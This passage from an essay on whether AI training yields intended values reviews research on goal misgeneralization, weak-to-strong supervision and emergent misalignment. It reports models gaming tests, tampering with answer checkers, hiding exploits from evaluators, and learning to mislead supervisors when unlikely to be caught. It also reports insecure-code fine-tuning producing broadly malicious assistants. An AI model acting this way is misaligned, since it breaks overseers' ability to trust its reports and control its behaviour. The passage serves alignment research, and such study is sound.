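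In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Something useful for getting reward had become a goal of its own, which resembles what Soares expects to happen with thinking and memory.

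In one experiment, agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so they mostly followed colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the effect but found that changing the random seed, the number that fixes training's random elements, could reverse the preference. When the training data don't separate two concepts, designers may be unable to predict which one an agent will follow.

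### A network drawn to both cheese and a corner

One of the maze networks gives some support to Turner's "in addition to". Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged at some point.

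The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In the others it went to the corner or stopped somewhere else. A simple statistical model could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three measures of distance. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby made the network more likely to pursue it. Shard theory predicts this kind of dependence on context.

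Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked the location of the cheese. When they raised a single number in one of these channels, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The intended goal was therefore present in the network and influenced its behaviour, but a proxy sometimes overrode it. This is better than the CoinRun result, but the mouse still failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes.

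### Levels that separate the proxy from the goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly when a level exposes a proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy, or way of behaving, that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. Training on such levels never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as it can. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal. For most purposes, the paper also requires this shortfall to exceed a fixed amount.

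Ordinary training can provably leave the proxy in place if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are too rare. Suppose the best possible score on each level is 1, and 1 per cent of levels distinguish the two. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average score, as real training easily might, this agent counts as a success. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which solutions the network tends to learn.

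The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible expected score on θ − expected score of π on θ.

An adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret on mazes where the cheese is elsewhere may be close to 1, however rare those mazes are, so the adversary will keep choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that nearly minimises its maximum regret will also score close to the best possible on the true goal, whatever mixture of these levels it later meets.

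They tested both kinds of training in three simple games. In two of them, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. These results are a serious problem for the elimination argument. An agent that practises on 10,000 mazes, 1 per cent of them distinguishing, meets about 100 that expose the corner as a proxy. By the earlier calculation, one would have been enough, but agents trained with this share in the corner game still went to the corner.

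Training against an adversary worked better. In the corner game, when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, every version of it produced agents that sought the cheese. The strongest version, which also edited levels and had access to the best possible score on each, worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Real trainers rarely know the best possible score. When the adversary had to estimate it, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. With no distinguishing levels to start with, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create some.

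The method also needs correct rewards on the unusual levels. If the rewards there are wrong, training against the adversary reinforces the mistake. Training against an adversary also takes special effort, so the results for ordinary training are a better guide to what happens by default. Those results suggest that varied experience does remove proxies, but that the share of experience that exposes a proxy matters as well as the number of exposures.

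### Whether early values keep out later ones

Turner's claim about gradient starvation requires the order of training to matter. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that it would matter much in very large networks, because each update changes such a network less and may strengthen every concept that would have helped, not just the established one. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which could make the order matter again. The commenter also found it too good to be true that the order of learning would provide just what alignment needs. Turner replied that effective learning methods may well have convenient properties, especially if people have the same ones.

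Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of order directly. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a new target. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

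Values from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features the new target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new target's other feature much less than it would have otherwise. For example, an agent that already seeks red things develops a weaker preference for crosses when its new target is a red cross. Turner's argument depends on this effect. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change what the agent ended up valuing.

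But the effect protects any established concept, including "shiny" if that forms first. Brown and Young also found that the agents preferred some features to others, and that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the yellow gem result showed the reverse. Their networks were small and learned from pixels, so the experiment does not settle the commenter's doubt about very large networks. It does support Turner's decision to start with a good concept of diamond and check the agent's values early.

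### Agents that already had the concepts

Turner's plan gives the agent a world model before its first reward, which none of the game agents described above had. A network that starts from pixels may learn "move right" because it hasn't yet learned to recognise a coin. An agent that already has a concept of a coin might learn to value the coin instead.

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, offer a partial test. They start from networks trained on large collections of images and text, which can often locate a named object in a picture. Most then learn to act by imitating demonstrations, without a reward function, so they give only indirect evidence about how reward creates values.

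*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated test for such robots. The three models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the standard tasks, which were almost identical to their training tasks. When the researchers moved the objects, success mostly collapsed, and all three failed completely once an object was far enough from its usual place. A model told to pick up the salad dressing did the same thing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models asked for a different object in a familiar scene nearly always went for the original one.

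*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, despite such failures, one model could still find objects after training on robot tasks. The researchers swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. Five of six models nearly always reached for the place where the object had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Inside π0.5, the parts of the network that processed the object's name attended to its new position.

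Zhang and colleagues then blocked each of the two routes by which an instruction could affect the robot's movements. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from instruction to action, which pulled the arm towards the object's old place, raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, the model reached them in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

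This closely parallels the networks that could recognise birds but relied on the background. The model had a usable concept of the object and its position, but still acted mostly on a proxy that had worked throughout training. So learning a good world model in advance doesn't remove a proxy by itself. The training data also have to include cases where the proxy fails, and *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such failures to robot datasets made up of narrow collections with large gaps between them.

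Reward may produce better generalization than imitation when training is more varied. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train a pretrained robot model to pick up objects and put them in containers, with 16 objects, 16 tables and varied positions. The model trained with rewards coped much better than one trained by imitation when positions were new or objects moved during the task, and moderately better with new objects and instructions. The two did about equally well with new backgrounds and textures. This is encouraging for the optimists, but the experiment didn't include cases where a proxy and the intended goal would lead to different actions, so we can't tell from it which one the model had learned to pursue.

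The optimists' argument also requires that experience with some proxies helps learners avoid others that training never exposes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found evidence of this in models that answer questions about pictures. After one model was trained on many different misleading cues, its accuracy on pictures with new kinds of misleading cue rose from 39.20 to 79.12 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 73.44 to 56.80 per cent, so it may partly have learned to ignore cues that are usually reliable. Adding ordinary pictures to the training set recovered some of this loss but reduced the gain on the misleading ones.

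Prior knowledge can also introduce proxies. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model moved through simple grid worlds towards a goal. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but objects such as keys also influenced its path when they had no use. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with pursuing the goal in its instructions.

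## Whether mistakes in the reward teach the learner to value the reward process

Varied experience removes a proxy such as shininess by giving the learner cases where the proxy and the reward don't match. It can't remove the reward process in the same way, because that process produces the reward and so always matches it. But whenever a sensor or a human rater makes a mistake, the reward doesn't match the intended concept, and the learner gets a case that counts against that concept.

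### Why the reward process always fits

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each stone that its supervisor accepts as a diamond and 0 for any other stone, and the supervisor is wrong about one stone in a hundred. A value function that tracks real diamonds has a mean squared error of 0.01, because it is off by 1 for one stone in a hundred. One that tracks "what the supervisor accepts" has an error of 0. With a perfect supervisor, both errors would be 0 and the rewards would not distinguish between the two concepts. If the supervisor sometimes pressed the wrong button by chance, neither value function could predict those slips, and both would have the same extra error. So the intended concept can at best predict the rewards as well as an accurate concept of the reward process does.

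But the learner's concept of the reward process may be inaccurate. An agent that knows little about its supervisor may have only a vague idea of what the supervisor accepts, so its concept of diamonds could predict the rewards better. Most hopes for learning the intended concept from flawed rewards depend on that concept being the better predictor.

An agent can also come to value different parts of the reward process. If it values stones that pass inspection, it will make good fakes. If it values the supervisor's approval, it may deceive the supervisor, and if it values the number the code records, it may rewrite the number. All three values fit the training rewards equally well as long as nobody tampers with anything.

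### Wentworth's window

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth accepts that any data people collect about what they want is only a proxy for it. He hopes the data will be too poor for the learner to discover this.

In Wentworth's scenario, the learner first trains only to predict the world. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that it will end up with a simple internal representation of human values, perhaps a direction in the activity of a few neurons, just as image networks have simple representations of trees. Developers then train the system on data about what people want, which is a proxy for human values. Because the system already represents human values, it can score well on the proxy by using that representation directly.

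This works only if the quality of the data falls within a certain range. The data must be good enough that human values predict them better than the other concepts the system could easily use. They must also be bad enough that the system can't work out how people collected them, since a model of the collection process would predict them even better. Wentworth warns that there may be no such range. He gives the second step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of succeeding if the first does. Multiplying this by his probability for the first step gives 7 to 14 per cent, and his overall figure is about 10 per cent.

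Wentworth expects most training objectives now in use to miss the window, because they differ so much from human values that even a little data reveals the difference. Developers might still find a suitable objective by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to behave well. But this also favours systems that only seem to behave well, and nothing in the procedure would detect them. He considers this the most likely way for the plan to fail. He halves his estimate for the long term, because people would have to rely on the system to help align its successors without being sure that it was aligned itself.

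Wentworth later said nearly everyone had misread one part of the argument. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are. One reviewer thought 10 per cent was much too high, and expected any success along these lines to come from people deliberately solving the remaining problems.

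### When a model of the rater pays for itself

Another reviewer restated Wentworth's argument in terms of learning theory. A learner needs fewer labels to find a rule that has a short description in terms of concepts the learner already has. The same idea gives a rough estimate of when the window closes.

Suppose you want to send a long list of labels, each "diamond" or "not diamond", to someone who can already see the stones. You could send the rule "label the diamonds" with a list of the rater's mistakes, or you could send a full model of the rater, which is longer than the rule but needs no list of mistakes. The better explanation of the labels is the one that makes the total message shorter.

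If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, pointing out the mistakes costs on average

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits per label.

Suppose the model of the rater takes 500 bits more to describe than the concept of a diamond. Correcting the diamond rule's mistakes takes 0.0808 bits per label, so the two total descriptions are equally long after 500/0.0808 labels, or about 6,200. After 1,000 labels, the corrections take only 81 bits, and the diamond rule still gives the shorter total. After 10,000 labels, they take 808 bits, and the model of the rater gives the shorter total. The shift is sharp because, in the usual Bayesian reading, each bit of difference in length doubles the odds. Another 1,000 labels beyond the crossover point make the model of the rater about 2⁸¹ times more probable than the diamond rule.

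All this assumes the rater's mistakes are predictable, for example because the rater always accepts a certain kind of fake. If the mistakes are purely random, even a perfect model of the rater can't predict which labels are wrong, so it never saves any bits to offset the extra 500.

The table also includes a simple pattern, such as "accepts anything cut like a gem", that takes only 20 extra bits to describe and accounts for all the mistakes.

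| Share of labels that are wrong | Bits saved per label | Labels until a 500-bit model pays | Labels until a 20-bit pattern pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | about 1,070 | about 43 |
| 1% | 0.08 | about 6,200 | about 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 44,000 | about 1,750 |

Better raters keep the window open longer, but making a tenth as many mistakes buys only about seven times as many labels.

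Neural networks don't literally look for the shortest description. Pope has objected that they readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of inferring the distant process that caused them, an inference people also find hard. Wentworth replied that the learner doesn't need to infer the whole process, because one simple pattern in the mistakes is enough. His example was a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the human raters as if it was grasping the ball.

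The number of extra bits needed to model the rater also depends on what the learner already knows. Wentworth's first step requires a system with a world model rich enough that human values have a short description in it. That world model will probably contain much about human mistakes too. If this reduces the extra bits from 500 to 50, the break-even point falls from 6,200 labels to about 620. Better prediction therefore shortens the descriptions of both concepts, and the window may narrow as systems improve.

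### How much harm an occasional wrong reward does

Wentworth has raised the same objection to Turner's diamond plan, because he thinks it relies on the trainers labelling every stone correctly. Turner replied that occasional wrong rewards do little harm. If trainers reward the agent 99 per cent of the time for approaching cut gems and 90 per cent of the time for uncut ones, he expects only a somewhat stronger preference for cut gems. He also imagines the trainers giving only 50 to 1,000 of these rewards, early in training, when the agent has a concept of diamonds but has never seen how its trainers assign rewards.

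Wentworth answered that the dangerous mistake is rewarding something the trainers don't want, such as a convincing fake, rather than failing to reward something they do want. A learner might easily have a concept that covers both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people, because jewellers use both in much the same way. Turner thought most rewards would have nothing to do with fakes, and that an established diamond concept would leave little prediction error to strengthen the broader one.

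The weighted-sum model used earlier for shiny diamonds gives some support to each of them. In the best case for Turner, "diamond" starts with a weight of 1 and "passes inspection" with a weight of 0. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and one reward in every hundred is for a fake that the agent recognises and the trainers don't. The fake raises the weight of "passes inspection". The next few real diamonds bring less reward than the agent predicted, so both weights fall until they again add up to 1. Overall, each fake reduces the weight of "diamond" by 5 per cent of its current value.

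After 1,000 rewards, ten of them for fakes, "diamond" still has a weight of 0.60. After 5,000 rewards, the weight is 0.08, and the agent values a good fake almost as much as a real diamond. So Turner's reply holds for training as short as he describes, but not for long training with the same kind of mistake. But if the agent gets an accidental reward while near a wall, the many later times when walls bring no reward will undo the effect.

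### Too much sculpting or too little

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is about this dependence on the length of training. Each update to the value function adjusts, or sculpts, the learner's desires to match the reward function more closely. If this goes on long enough, the desires will also match the reward function's mistakes, and the learner will want to exploit those mistakes. Byrnes compares this pressure to a river flowing toward the sea, and warns that the learning algorithm may find a way around any barrier its designers build.

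Stopping these updates early would prevent this over-sculpting. But a learner whose desires stop changing too soon keeps whatever values it had at that point. Those values may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random seed, and its concepts may generalize badly to new situations. In these terms, goal misgeneralization comes from failing to update desires that need to change, and specification gaming comes from updates that make desires worse. Byrnes describes this as a choice between two bad options and has no general solution.

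A learner may itself avoid experiences that would change what it values. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them, and the agent in Turner's plan likewise avoids updates that would weaken its desire for diamonds. This helps only if the agent wants diamonds before it learns to exploit gaps in the labels. In a discussion of the plan, Wentworth thought the opposite order more likely, because he expects learners to pick up patterns in the labels well before they can control their own training. Others replied that, to keep wanting diamonds, an agent mostly just has to go on pursuing them.

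Wentworth's window for stopping training exists only if the learner finds the intended concept before it finds the flaws in the data. Byrnes also doubts that the intended concept is generally the simpler one. Both "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" require a model of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that a learner would pick up the second first, because it is directly connected to something the learner can observe, the other person's annoyance. In that case training goes wrong from the first update, and stopping at a different time would not help.

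Suppose an AI tries to mislead its supervisor 100 times. The supervisor notices 90 of the attempts and gives each a reward of −1, and gives the other ten a reward of +1. The average reward for misleading the supervisor is −0.8, so an AI that can't tell which attempts will succeed learns to dislike all of them. An AI that can tell learns to expect −1 from clumsy attempts and +1 from skilful ones. The same rewards can therefore teach a less capable AI not to mislead its supervisor, and a more capable one to do so only when it expects to go unnoticed.

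### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers can test part of this by letting a weak AI model take the place of the fallible human rater. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct labels and used its predictions, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. They then compared the large model, or student, with a copy trained on correct labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

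(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

For example, if the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language tasks, but usually only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. This last result is the least encouraging for alignment, because developers use models trained to make such predictions to supply rewards.

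Some of the students also showed something like over-sculpting. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task and 15 more on the language tasks. But finding that moment required correct labels, which designers lack in the cases that matter.

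Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. When they flipped labels at random, students learned the underlying task and ignored the flips. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students picked up the mistakes quickly. In the most extreme version, they added the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average gap recovered fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. These results closely match the description-length calculation, because students filtered out the mistakes they couldn't predict and learned the ones that had a short description.

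Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This result supports the optimists, but Burns and colleagues were cautious about it because their students may have had no ready concept of how a small language model goes wrong. They expect future systems to have very clear concepts of human behaviour, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate.

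Later theory supports the distinction between kinds of mistake. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that, for a class of linear learners, a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, while the student's error is 3 in one world, better than its supervisors, and 6 in the other, worse than them. Li and Cai also construct two worlds that look identical to anyone without correct labels, although the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other. A designer cannot determine which world is real from any amount of unlabelled data, but can do so with a modest number of correct labels.

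Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied simple image networks mathematically and found that, with plenty of data, the learner corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can get worse if training continues. Wentworth's window requires this pattern. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, proved a more hopeful result for another simple kind of learner. Its error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even when its teacher's error doesn't fall at all. Neither result covers a learner that understands its teacher.

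Special methods can do much better than plain training. *Trust Functions* (2026) finds that students inherit systematic mistakes, and proposes learning when to trust the weak teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.5 billion. They could check their score on the test data as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, although their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. When the researchers tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved the result by only 0.5 points,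 within the noise.

The students in these experiments learned to label things and didn't have goals or make plans, so the experiments can show whether training reproduces a rater's mistakes but not whether an agent would come to value them. The results of plain training matter most for alignment by default. With plain training, students corrected many of the mistakes that were hard to predict but few of those that were easy to predict.

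### Correct rewards for the wrong reasons

Removing every mistake from the labels may not be enough either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with tests for checking the solution. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

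The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required a hack, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They kept only the honest solutions and checked them with another model and by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they removed the instruction that encouraged hacking and trained the model on these examples. On new problems of the same type, the trained model hacked more than before. When they kept the instruction during training, the same kind of honest examples made the model hack less.

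The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. Training strengthened this reasoning along with the answers. Turner argues that the result supports his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, whatever the designer meant to reward. In the weighted-sum model, "passing the tests" was active when the approval arrived, so it gained value even though the answer was honest.

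The honest examples also raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o, a larger model, but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. The experiment used one type of problem, and the researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They also trained the models to imitate selected answers, which is similar to training with rewards but not the same.

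The experiment shows that designers can't make a system safe just by checking its outputs, as pessimists have long argued. But it also complicates the pessimists' case, because if the thoughts behind an action matter this much, a few wrong rewards may do little harm to an agent that was thinking about diamonds when it received them.

A few wrong examples can also do harm. Lu Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The environment records separately whether the check passed and whether the answer was right. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of the examples they imitated contained tampering.

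### Exploiting a reward and valuing it

Specification gaming is now common in leading models. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models have exploited loopholes in evaluations more often since the previous year's edition. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

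OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in tests by METR, an independent evaluator, that METR couldn't reliably measure its ability. METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete half the time. The model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted solutions it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate rose to over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, and that METR considered neither figure reliable.

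Developers see similar behaviour in their own research. The agents that Wen and colleagues used to study weak supervision found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. They also discovered the correct labels of some test examples by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they blocked some of them, the agents found new ones.

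Several motives other than valuing reward could produce the same behaviour in these models. A model may want the tests to pass, a proxy that usually comes just before the reward. It may have a habit of treating test cases specially, with no further goal. Or it may think the user wants a high score by any means. This last explanation fits the study by Wen and colleagues fairly well, since the agents' task was to increase a number.

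Cheating in METR's tests normally brings a model no reward, because evaluators don't train the model on the results. A model that wanted only reward, and knew this, would have no reason to cheat. It might cheat if it believed it was still in training, but habit or a desire to pass tests would explain the cheating without that belief. We would expect both if past rewards for passing tests had strengthened whatever led the model to pass.

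The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reports that models reason about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat. So the concept of a grader is often active when the model chooses what to do, and credit assignment can attach value to that concept. The survey also cites Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that does this may not distinguish the exploit from the task.

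When a model covers its tracks, its behaviour is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because it has little reason to hide something it thinks its users want. Concealment resembles Byrnes's "don't get caught" more than a desire for reward itself. Reward hacking in training can also lead to bad behaviour in unrelated situations, so a model may conceal what it does without having been rewarded for concealment. To show that a model values reward itself, researchers would have to find it pursuing reward even when this no longer passes a test, completes a task or pleases a user.

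## What learning from human text first changes

The game-playing agents had to learn their concepts and goals at the same time, starting from pixels. Developers of language models first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pretraining), then shape its behaviour with example answers or rewards (fine-tuning). When it receives its first reward, the model can already tell an honest answer from an evasive one, and it has read more about kindness, fraud and diamonds than any person could.

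### The argument from pretraining

Some optimists think this order solves much of the problem. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay that argues against this view, attributes it to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, among others. On this view, current models already reason well about morality. Human values appear throughout the text that models learn from and are natural abstractions, so capable learners will converge on them. Alignment should therefore be fairly easy and get easier as models grow. Beren Millidge has likewise argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities.

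Turner chose the same order for the diamond agent because training can strengthen an existing concept more easily than build a new one. When a trainer rewards a language model's honest answer, "honesty" is probably among the active concepts. A goal that no person has ever had would have to form without supporting text. Pretraining may also provide the first step in Wentworth's scenario, a simple representation of human values.

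But people also write about swindlers, flatterers and tyrants, and pretraining makes those concepts just as easy to use. The argument gives good reason to expect that a language model will pick up some human concept from its fine-tuning, but much less reason to expect that it will be the one its designers intended.

### Insecure code and a malicious assistant

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for help with Python. Every answer contained a security vulnerability that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. They called this emergent misalignment.

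*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls in that experiment. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The second is more informative because it shows that the insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose mattered because it explained the assistant's behaviour without implying malice.

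Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments and directs the research group Truthful AI, gave a fuller explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot's model simulates a character, the assistant, and fine-tuning changes that character. An assistant that sabotages Python programs but is honest and kind about everything else would be a very strange character, and pretraining text contains far fewer characters like that than generally malicious ones.

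Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a probability of 99 per cent to a helpful assistant, 0.99 per cent to a generally malicious one, and 0.01 per cent to one that is malicious only in code. The helpful assistant writes insecure code by accident 5 per cent of the time, and the other two do so on purpose 90 per cent of the time. If a user asks for insecure code, all three provide it 90 per cent of the time. In ordinary conversation, the generally malicious assistant gives a helpful answer 30 per cent of the time and the others 90 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

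| Training examples | Helpful | Generally malicious | Malicious only in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Ten insecure programs nobody asked for | about 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Ten insecure programs the user asked for | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Ten insecure programs nobody asked for and ten helpful conversations | about 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

More insecure programs would leave the ratio between the two malicious characters at 99 to 1, where pretraining set it, because both characters predict such programs equally well. The diamond agent had the same problem with "diamond" and "shiny", except that here the advantage comes from a character's familiarity instead of a concept's salience.

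A network doesn't carry out this calculation, and the stated purpose protected less than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational control with the later GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added wording that resembled the training requests, saying that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent on average. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3 per cent. So in at least one model, the stated purpose had confined the malicious behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

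### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Edward Turner (not the Turner of the diamond plan) and Anna Soligo directly tested whether a narrow form of misbehaviour is harder to learn than a general one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they and their colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in response to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions.

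They first tried to confine the misalignment to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment disappeared when they reduced the bad advice to one part in twelve, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. They succeeded by penalizing the model for answering non-medical questions differently from the original model. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, the model could seem aligned outside medicine, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made.

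The network can therefore represent the narrow solution. To find out why ordinary training doesn't produce it, the researchers compared the narrow and general solutions on two properties. One is efficiency, which is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the network. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its best fit, and even then it fitted the bad medical advice less well than the general solution did.

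For stability, they mixed noise into the learned parameters:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where x is the original set of parameters, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution got worse faster as ε increased. The researchers also trained a model to the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data alone. The model moved back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

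Surprisingly, general malice fits bad medical advice better than a rule about medicine does. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers offers a possible explanation. A narrow model has to identify which questions are medical, and training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the narrow model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 95 of 100 medical questions, but misclassifies the other five as non-medical and gives it only 0.01. A generally malicious model gives it 0.9 every time. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its loss is worse. The standard loss, the average of −ln p, is 0.28 for the narrow model and 0.11 for the general one.

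This is still a hypothesis. One commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat the doubtful ones as medical. Another pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and that a model may absorb this instruction more easily than it learns a conditional rule. A third said that any solution found under an additional penalty should be expected to fit worse. The best answer to this last objection is that the model returned to the general solution after the penalty was removed. If the narrow solution had fitted as well, there would have been no reason for the model to move away from it.

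Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data as well while leaving the model better aligned in general. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would later answer a given question, which suggests that pretraining had already determined much of the pattern.

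### Characters inside the network

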